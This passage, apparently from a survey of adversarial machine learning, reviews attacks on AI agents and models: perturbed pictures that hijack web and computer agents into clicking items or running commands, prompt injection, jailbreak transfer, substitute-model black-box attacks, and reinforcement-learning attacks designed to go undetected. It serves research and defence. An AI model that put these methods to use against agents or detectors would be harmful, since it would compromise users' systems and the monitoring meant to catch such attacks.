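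Some of these agents also use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words. The success rates for agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o were as follows.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text added to the page | 40% |
| Picture altered to fool a captioner with known weights | 31% |
| Altered picture, with GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% |
| Altered picture, no captions | 10% |

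For the two attacks in the lower rows, the attackers did not know the weights of any part of the agent and computed the changes on other models. The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time against an agent based on the older GPT-4V.

Attackers who know the main model's weights do much better. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to make an agent based on Meta's Llama 3.2 crash the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They altered about a seventh of the screen, either in part of a desktop background or in a picture in a social media post. They changed brightness only in whole steps, so these attacks do not depend on the loophole in the Atari result.

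A picture made for one request and one screen never worked on a different screen. Pictures made for many requests and screens at once worked on new requests and screens every time when the model always chose its most probable output, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose with normal randomness. They worked less often, 42% and 67% of the time for the two goals, when the agent reached an unfamiliar version of the social media page after several steps of its own. The attack failed on a model that the researchers had not used to make the picture.

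Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tried to make shopping and booking agents click on the attacker's item instead of the one they would have chosen. Across 2,250 tasks, the agents clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average, with image changes of at most 16 brightness steps. On the shopping tasks, halving this limit to 8 steps lowered success from 93.8% to 73.2%. The attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time after JPEG compression, which alters an image more than rounding does. These averages come from page layouts the researchers had used to make the attack, but new layouts lowered success by only about 2 to 8 percentage points.

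A much harder goal is to make an agent type a command that changes the user's files or stops a service. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 600 cases on five models, with changes of up to about 32 brightness steps. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the parser accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the command took effect in 20.3%. One model wrote the text every time, but the command never took effect. Measuring only the model's text would therefore have greatly overstated the danger. The patch also had to be placed precisely. In a separate test, it worked in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight nearby positions.

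The last three studies used models whose weights anyone can download, and many of the models were small. Their high success rates do not apply directly to commercial models with secret weights. The 10% to 31% success rates that Wu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o are a closer guide for those models, though the measurements are old.

### Perturbations and planted instructions

An attacker can also try prompt injection, which means writing an instruction on a web page, for instance in a product description, in the hope that the agent follows it. The model reads the instruction correctly but wrongly follows text that did not come from the user, whereas a perturbation makes it misread the picture itself. A person looking at the page can find a planted instruction if it is visible, but a perturbed picture looks like an ordinary photograph.

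Researchers' names for these attacks do not always follow this distinction. Liu and colleagues call their attack "command injection", although the picture contains no readable command. The attack on the captioner combines both kinds of mistake. In 92% of cases, the captioner misread the picture and wrote the attacker's text. GPT-4o then read this caption correctly and sometimes acted on it.

The two kinds of attack call for different defences. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because it was trained to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Such training seems less likely to help when the model misperceives a product, because there is no instruction to ignore. In Han and colleagues' tests, a program that looks for planted instructions in a page's text lowered the success rate of their altered pictures only from 91.9% to 86.5%.

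Planted instructions also carry over between agents more easily than perturbations do, perhaps because any capable model can read them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that successful attacks of this kind work on other agents without further adjustment and that current defences remain vulnerable to them. Perturbations depend more on the particular model, but people are less likely to notice them.

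It is hard to say which attack is more effective. Added text worked in 40% of Wu and colleagues' tasks, but a different form of added text worked in only 5% to 10% of Han and colleagues' tasks. The two groups used different models and goals. According to the 2026 benchmark, studies also define success differently. Some count a click on the planted content, while others require the attacker to achieve the final goal.

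### Robots with cameras

Some robots now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Tests on these robots examine whether an attack can work through a real camera, which the Atari experiments left open. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed a printed patch 18 centimetres square in the camera's view of a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a textured ball 3 centimetres wide lowered the success rates of two other models by 31% to 40% on average.

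These attacks work through a camera because they use visible objects instead of tiny changes to pixels. But ordinary disturbances also badly affect these robots, so it is harder to tell how much of the damage comes from the attacker's design. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a patch on the robot's arm made it fail every task, but the failure rate was also 48% with Gaussian noise and 85% with noise that turns scattered pixels black or white. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models under disturbances that weren't designed to fool them, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the view did the most harm, cutting success rates to about a third of their usual level.

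A printed patch also blocks part of the view, so the fairest comparison is with a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) criticises earlier studies of how robots recover from attacks for omitting such controls. This criticism is weaker for the attacks on computer agents, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to make an agent type one particular command. Liu and colleagues confirmed that random patches did not reliably produce the attacker's text, and that harmless pictures of the same size did not trigger the attack.

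## Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradient directly, but can instead compute an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target. Such examples often fool the target too, a property called transferability. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between labels, and there are several theories of why they do.

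### Measuring transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define transfer from a model $f$ to a model $f'$ by counting inputs:

$$\Omega_X(f,f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x)\}\right|.$$

Here $X$ is a set of ordinary inputs and $\delta_x$ is the perturbation that fools $f$ on input $x$. Dividing by the number of inputs gives a transfer rate. A targeted attack transfers only if $f'$ gives the output the attacker chose.

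The two models can differ in several ways:

- starting weights, when the same network begins training from different random numbers;
- architecture, such as the number and type of layers;
- training data;
- training algorithm, as when one model is a neural network and the other a decision tree, or when DQN trained one agent and TRPO the other.

A transfer rate needs a baseline. The second model makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and random noise may cause more.

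### Training a substitute

To use transfer, an attacker needs a suitable model to compute the attack on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* how to build one without the victim model's weights or training data. Their attacker can only send inputs to the victim model and read the labels it returns.

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
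2. The victim labels them, and the attacker trains a substitute network on the results.
3. The attacker moves each input a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for the victim's label. This adds new inputs near the places where labels change.
4. The attacker sends the new inputs to the victim for labelling, trains the substitute again, and repeats the process.
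5. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute with FGSM and sends them to the victim.

If $S_\rho$ is the set of inputs in round $\rho$, $F$ the substitute and $\tilde O(x)$ the victim's label, the third step is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho.$$

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained for them. Starting from 150 digits, they built a substitute that was right only 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the victim. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the victim misclassified 84% of the altered digits. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67% and the victim misclassified 79%. The substitute doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as its boundaries resemble the victim's.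 *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that 800 queries were enough to make models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96% and 89% of adversarial examples made with a substitute.

### The first evidence, from handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples also fool networks trained on entirely different data. To test this, they split the MNIST training digits in half and trained three networks. Networks A and B had different architectures and learned from the first half. Network C had the same architecture as A but learned from the second half. The table gives each network's error rate on altered test digits.

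| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of similar size (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
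| Change for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, the changes made for A caused errors on 5.9% of digits in C, compared with 2.4% for noise. This difference is small, so the original claim was too strong for these examples. The enlarged changes support it much better, with 43% errors compared with 2.7% for noise. The smallest change moves a digit just across A's boundary, and C's boundary usually seems to lie a little further in the same direction.

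Sharing training data mattered more than sharing an architecture. The enlarged changes caused error rates of 96% to 98% between A and B, which were trained on the same half of the data, but 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. These rates are rough because they come from only three small networks.

In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues took the six MNIST models whose distortions they had measured and tested each on examples made for the others. The linear model with a very strong penalty on large weights misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered for the smaller two-layer network, but this is not evidence of transfer, because it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits. The two-layer networks made no errors on the unaltered training digits, so their errors on the altered ones do show transfer. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits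 altered for the larger one, while the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of those altered for the smaller one.

### Photographs and chosen labels

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 100 photographs and five large ImageNet networks. When any wrong label counted as a success, a second network misclassified 61% to 95% of the images made to fool the first. The typical change was about 23 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. Changes of less than two steps also fooled the first network but transferred poorly, which fits the digit results.

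Chosen labels hardly transferred. The second network gave the attacker's label for at most 4% of images, and larger changes did not help. Liu and colleagues then searched for a change that worked on four networks at once, by minimising

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\, J_i(x^*)_t\right),$$

where $J_i(x^*)_t$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label $t$ for the altered image $x^*$. The fifth network, which they had not used in the search, gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images. They also tried some of these images on Clarifai, a commercial service with a different set of labels. By their own judgement, its answer was close to the chosen label for 18% of them, against 2% for images made with a single network.

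Better methods have since raised the rate for single networks too, so the early failures were partly due to the methods used. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a separate network to produce the changes, and 47% of the chosen labels transferred between two networks of different design.

### Sentences chosen for another system

Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddAny against each of their four main reading systems, then tested the resulting paragraphs on the other three. The four systems were Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble of several. A lower F1 score means a more damaging attack.

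| System used to make the attack | AddSent: that system | AddSent: the other three | AddAny: that system | AddAny: the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 27.3 | 33.4–40.3 | 7.6 | 54.1–60.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 29.4 | 31.6–40.2 | 11.7 | 44.9–54.8 |
| BiDAF, single | 34.3 | 32.7–37.4 | 4.8 | 46.4–60.5 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 34.2 | 32.7–38.3 | 2.7 | 25.0–51.1 |

AddSent transferred well, but most of its effect did not depend on a particular system. A randomly chosen AddSent sentence lowered the single BiDAF network's score from 75.5 to 45.7. The sentence that worked best on the single Match-LSTM network lowered BiDAF's score to 40.3, and the one that worked best on BiDAF itself lowered it to 34.3. Compared with a random sentence, choosing the sentence on Match-LSTM therefore gave about half the further drop that choosing it on BiDAF did.

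AddAny's ten-word strings did far more damage to the system they were made for than to other systems. Strings made for Match-LSTM still lowered BiDAF's score by 18 points, perhaps because they often contain words from the question, which could mislead any system that matches words.

### Speech recognisers

Targeted attacks on speech recognisers transferred worst. *SoK* (2020), a survey by Hadi Abdullah and colleagues, tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on copies of DeepSpeech trained on the same data with the same settings. The researchers made 17,243 recordings that one copy transcribed as a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". No other copy transcribed any of them as the chosen phrase, even when it had started training from the same random numbers. About 240,000 recordings made with PGD also failed to transfer.

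Some attacks transferred when the target phrase was close to what the speaker had said. When the attackers targeted the recogniser's second most likely transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

*SoK* attributes the poor transfer of attacks between speech recognisers to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out the training calculations. This can't be the whole explanation, because image networks differ from each other far more and still share weaknesses. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for other causes in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They built a small recogniser for nine spoken digits, changed one part at a time, and measured how well attacks transferred between five copies of each version.

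| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Basic version, one digit per recording | 42% |
| Hand-designed frequency features removed | 60% |
| Recurrent layer replaced | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a row of letters | 99% |
| 30 words to recognise instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording | 4% |

Pictures of digits transferred less well (19%) than spoken digits through the same basic network, so sound itself was not the obstacle. The length of the output mattered a great deal. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. But length can't be the only cause, because Abdullah and colleagues had earlier changed parts of the full DeepSpeech, and its transfer rate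 stayed at zero whatever they changed.

Other researchers disagree that speech attacks are bound to fail on other models. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the attacks in *SoK* fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack whose designers added random noise during the search. Its recordings transferred from Kaldi, an open recogniser, to the commercial iFlytek, though *SoK* suggests that iFlytek was using a version of Kaldi. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) provides a stronger counterexample, finding that targeted attacks transfer between newer recognisers that first learn from unlabelled speech.

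### Agents that gather their own data

Behzadan and Munir's attack relied on transfer because they computed their changes to the input on a copy of the agent they were attacking. Huang and colleagues then tested transfer between fully trained Atari agents.

Researchers had reason to doubt that an attack on one agent would work on another. Image classifiers usually learn from a fixed collection of pictures, but an agent learns from the screens it reaches through its own moves. Different starting weights lead to different moves and therefore different screens, so two agents with similar scores might have learned to respond to different features.

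In the first test, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings, but not its starting weights. The attacker computed each perturbation on another agent trained with the same algorithm. In the second test, the attacker also did not know the algorithm or settings, and computed the perturbations on an agent trained with a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues tried every such pairing of their best agents.

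The attacks reduced an agent's return most when the attacker knew its weights, less when the perturbation came from another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least when the two algorithms differed. Even then, the return fell significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. Agents trained on separately gathered experience therefore shared weaknesses, perhaps because agents that play the same game well see similar screens.

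The $\ell_1$ attack was an exception, because for most games and algorithms it did nearly as much damage when computed from an agent trained with a different algorithm as when computed from the victim's own weights. A false ball, like the one it added in Pong, might mislead any agent that tracks the ball. Huang and colleagues did not compare its changes with equally large random ones, so some of the damage may have had nothing to do with the agent used to compute the attack. They also gave all their agents the same network architecture, so the results don't show whether attacks transfer between agents with different architectures.

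### Shared weaknesses and individual quirks

The attacker's goal explains part of this pattern. Attacks that needed only some wrong output transferred well between image classifiers and fairly well between agents, while attacks that needed a chosen label or phrase mostly failed to transfer. But AddSent and AddAny both needed only a wrong answer, and only AddSent transferred well.

Of the two text attacks, AddSent exploits the reading systems' shared tendency to match words instead of meaning, while AddAny adjusts each word to one system's probabilities. Similarly, an image that has to fool four networks at once cannot depend on the quirks of one. In speech, signal processing attacks exploit the way recognisers turn sound into features. Abdullah and colleagues report that even the targeted versions transfer, although they sound like noise to people. Transfer therefore seems to depend more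 on what an attack exploits than on its goal, though an exact goal makes transfer harder because fewer changes achieve it.

Some attacks also transfer much better than others between large models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) studied jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content it would normally refuse to, on 16 vision-language models. Jailbreaks written as text transferred, succeeding up to 100% of the time on models that the researchers had not used to make them. Earlier jailbreaks hidden in images had transferred little or not at all between models of this kind, even when their designers searched on eight models at once. A likely reason is that all the models receive the same words, but each converts an image into its own internal numbers.

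Attacks on images can transfer between large models when the goal is less demanding. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) disrupts a model's understanding of a picture and reports strong transfer to a range of open models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) made its examples for the task of matching pictures with captions, and also tested them on models that describe pictures or locate objects in them. Success depended on the pair of models, and good transfer from one to the other did not guarantee good transfer in reverse. Altered pictures also worked on some screen-reading agents they were not made for, but failed on others.

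## Attacks planned over many steps

A single wrong action may not harm an agent, so researchers judge an attack by its outcome rather than by one wrong output. Some attackers try to reduce the agent's return as much as possible. Others try to bring the agent to a chosen state, such as a car hitting an obstacle. Either goal may require a series of wrong actions and sometimes a few right ones.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) show a Pong episode in which an altered image at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. A similar change at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the score.

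### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who can alter any of the $L$ observations in an episode has $2^L$ ways to choose which ones. Lin and colleagues describe the choice with a switch $b_t$ for each step, which is 1 if the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta_t$ and 0 if not. With at most $\Gamma$ altered steps, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } R(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\,\dots,\,s_L+b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma,$$

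where $R$ is the expected return. Solving this exactly is impractical, because each observation depends on what the agent did before. They therefore used a simple rule, which is to attack when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. Their measure of preference is the highest action probability minus the lowest:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s).$$

The attacker alters the observation whenever $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN agent, softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities, as in the attack by Huang and colleagues.

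Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so $c$ is about 0.07 and the choice of action hardly matters. If the Q-values are 5, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, and $c$ is about 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would alter only the second observation.

Lin and colleagues altered observations using Carlini and Wagner's image attack, with the agent's least preferred action as the target. They stopped the search once the largest pixel change was below 0.007, or just under two brightness steps. They tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games and found that, on average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them.

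When applied to Q-values, the preference measure depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the game or the best way to play it, but it turns Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 into 20, 19 and 18, and raises $c$ from 0.07 to about 0.57. The attacker therefore has to choose the threshold, or rescale the Q-values, for each agent.

Kos and Song used a different signal, the A3C agent's value function, which estimates how good the agent's current state is. They altered a Pong frame only when this estimate was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a point. This timed attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective, but altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, was not. They show the results only in graphs, for one game and one training algorithm, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

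The two rules can lead to attacks at different moments. The value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect, while the preference measure estimates how much its next action matters. In Pong, if the ball is already past the opponent's paddle, the value is high but no action can change the result. The preference measure therefore seems better for timing attacks in principle, though the two studies did not compare the rules.

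### Attacks that are fast enough to use

An attacker has to compute perturbations fast enough to keep up with the game. Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and reused it for the next nine. They found that this did as much harm as computing a new one for every frame, probably because successive frames look much alike.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every observation. They recorded one episode and used a variant of Lin and colleagues' measure to select the states where the agent's choice mattered most. They then adjusted the perturbation until it changed the agent's action in most of those states. The perturbation was limited to 0.01 per pixel, or about two and a half brightness steps, and reduced returns by up to 100% on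 Breakout, Freeway and Pong.

Adding the stored perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with about 1.8 for earlier attacks. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, so both are fast enough. The objection about speed applies mainly to attacks that search for each perturbation in many steps, such as the one Lin and colleagues used.

Tekgul and Marchal's other, more serious objection is that three of the four frames in an Atari observation are already in the agent's memory when the newest one arrives. An attack that computes new changes for all four would have to alter that memory, and an attacker who could do so would hardly need adversarial examples. One version of Tekgul and Marchal's own attack avoids this problem by adding the same change to every frame as it arrives.

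### Leading an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second attack, the "enchanting" attack, tries to bring the agent to a chosen state within $H$ steps. The attacker trains a video prediction model, which takes the current screen and a series of actions and predicts the resulting screen. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the 400 that end closest to the target screen, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this several times to find a good plan.
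2. It alters the current observation so that the agent takes the first action of the plan.
3. The agent acts, and the game produces a new screen.
4. The attacker makes a new plan from that screen, in case the agent did not take the intended action or the prediction was wrong.

In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and are hard to predict.

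Lin and colleagues created the targets by taking random actions in the game and recording the screen they reached. Every target was therefore reachable, but not necessarily harmful to the agent. They counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target in $\ell_2$ distance, which gives little weight to a small object such as a ball. They did not report how often the agent came this close without an attack. This omission matters most for short plans, because screens a few steps apart look similar even without one. The results show that an attacker can steer an agent for some time, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can cause a particular harmful outcome.

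Carlini and Wagner's speech attack also had to produce a long series of chosen outputs, but it did not have to replan. The recording is complete before the recogniser starts and the recogniser's output can't change it, so the attacker can adjust all of it at once. This is true even for Whisper, which uses its earlier words to predict the next one. An agent's next observation depends on its last action, and usually on chance as well, so the attacker can't compute all the perturbations in advance without a reliable model of the game.

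Attacks on screen-reading agents have the same difficulty, which may be why the altered pictures in *MIP against Agent* worked less often after the agent had taken several steps.

### A model of the strongest attacker

Timing rules and sampled plans may miss the most damaging attack. To define that attack, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

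A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. An SA-MDP adds a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent in place of $s$. At each step, the attacker picks a state $\nu(s)$ from this set, and the agent chooses its action with probabilities $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state $s$. For example, an attacker who changes only a car's GPS reading may cause the car to drive into a wall.

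The model covers only attacks on observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work since 2021, lists five possible targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy.

Suppose the agent has finished training and its policy no longer changes. To the attacker, the agent is then just another part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state $s$, acts by choosing a false state $\hat s$, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of the next state is

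$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. It follows that a strongest attacker exists under the usual mathematical conditions, and that it does not need to act at random. If $\tilde V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under this attacker, then

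$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

For each false state it could show the agent, the attacker works out what the agent would probably do and what that would lead to later. It then shows the state that leads to the worst result for the agent. In a small environment, a program can find $\tilde V$ exactly by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly.

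### When no policy is best

Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder. For example, a game might have one move and two possible states, L and R. The agent earns 1 for moving left in state L or right in state R, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can make either state look like the other.

| Policy | Return if the true state is L | Return if the true state is R |
|---|---|---|
| Left on seeing L, right on seeing R | 0 | 0 |
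| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy's return is 1 without an attacker and 0 with one. In general, let $p$ be the probability that the agent moves left when it sees L, and $q$ the probability that it moves left when it sees R. If the true state is L, the attacker shows whichever state makes a left move less likely, so the return is $\min(p,q)$. If the true state is R, the return is $1-\max(p,q)$. These two returns add up to at most 1, so no policy can be best in both states, which would require a return of 1 in each.

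Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen in an SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best in every state and never needs to act at random. In an SA-MDP, there may be no best policy at all, and a policy that acts at random may be better in some state than any given policy that does not, as the coin toss is here. Their own example has three states. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in each state without an attacker and 0 with one, while acting at random keeps a value of 50 either way. (The printed list of transitions for this example conflicts with the accompanying text, in which one of the two actions means staying put. The values fit the text.)

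These results leave room for defence. A designer who knows how often each state occurs can look for the policy with the highest average return. If the true state is L 70% of the time, always moving left earns 0.7 on average, while tossing a coin earns 0.5. The proof covers only policies that respond to the current observation, and an agent with a memory might notice that its observations are inconsistent.

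Zhang and colleagues also showed that the loss from an attack is limited if the policy barely changes its action probabilities within the perturbation budget. The loss is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute size and $D$ is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $R_{\max}D$ is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can cost more than 100 in any case, so the bound tells a designer something new only when $D$ is below about 0.005. The theorem has been more useful as a reason to train policies that change little than as a guarantee.

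### Attackers that learn

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by much of the same group, put the attacker's side of this theory into practice. Its first example was a small grid containing a target and several traps. The agent, which used a table of states and actions instead of a neural network, reached the target easily. An attacker that could report the agent's position as any neighbouring cell made the agent run into a trap again and again. An agent can therefore be vulnerable without the oversensitivity of neural networks, because its policy relies on accurate observations. A policy with a memory, computed for this particular attacker, avoided almost all of the harm.

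For larger tasks, they trained a neural network as the attacker. It receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program cuts back to the budget. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and it learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights, but it must play many episodes against the agent and see its rewards.

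This worked well on simulated robots, whose observations are short lists of joint positions and speeds, but an attack on an agent playing a video game has to choose a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the task in two. A "director" learns which action the agent should take next to do the most harm in the long run. An "actor" then uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, which is much easier to learn than choosing a change for every pixel. However, the actor needs access to the agent's weights.

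Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on several Atari games. The table gives average returns for DQN agents.

| Game | Budget per pixel | No attack | Huang and colleagues' attack | Attacker that learns every pixel | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
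| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The attacker that learned the change to every pixel had almost no effect in most of these games after the same amount of training. The director and actor together made the Pong agent lose every point with changes of about a twentieth of a brightness step. Rounding to whole brightness steps would erase these changes, as it would Huang and colleagues' smallest ones, so the comparison shows only how much planning adds to an attack.

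On the robots, both learned attackers did better than attacks based only on gradients. The first gradient attack in the next table changes the agent's action as much as possible at each step. The second uses estimated Q-values to look for the most harmful action. All the agents were trained with PPO and earn reward mainly by moving forward.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Lowest estimated Q-value | Learned attacker | Director and actor |
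|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Zhang and colleagues observed that the earlier attacks typically stopped the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, while the learned attacker made them move backwards, which explains the negative returns. Random noise alone reduced the Hopper's and Walker's returns by about a third, so the budgets here are large enough to disturb some agents without any planning.

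Sun and colleagues proved that their method would find the strongest attack if the director learned perfectly and the actor always found the best perturbation. Neither condition holds in practice, and the simpler learned attacker reduced the HalfCheetah agent's return more. The drop in return under a learned attack is therefore only a lower bound on the drop that the strongest attack could cause.

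### Why the worst attack may include right actions

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid to explain why forcing a wrong action at every step can be a poor attack. To reach either the prize or the trap, the agent has to pass through one particular cell and move right from it. An attacker who stops the agent from moving right there also keeps it out of the trap. To do the most harm, the attacker has to let the agent move right and mislead it later.

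Their attack starts by training a separate policy to earn the lowest possible return in the same environment, without involving the victim. This takes only 1,000 training steps for the robots. The attack then uses a standard targeted method to alter each of the victim's observations so that the victim acts as this policy would.

In their tests, the method did more harm than the learned attacker of 2021 on three of the four robots. It reduced the Hopper's return to 112, compared with 637 for the learned attacker. The exception was the HalfCheetah, whose return fell to −315 under the method and −658 under the learned attacker. One weakness is that the worst policy may call for actions that no perturbation within the budget can make the victim take. The director in Sun and colleagues' attack learns from what the victim actually does, so it can adjust to this limit.

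### Attacks that stay hard to notice over time

Lin and colleagues attacked fewer steps partly to avoid detection. But even a small change to one observation can reveal an attack if the changed observation doesn't fit the ones before and after it. For example, a pole may look normal in each of two consecutive frames, but if it leans left in the first and right in the second, it has moved in a way that a real pole doesn't.

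Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limited how much the attack changes the whole sequence of observations and actions. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of these sequences without an attack and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution with one. The attacker tries to minimise the return subject to

$$\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le d.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how easily an observer could use samples to tell the two distributions apart, and $d$ is the limit. If the divergence is zero, even a perfect detector given only these sequences can do no better than chance.

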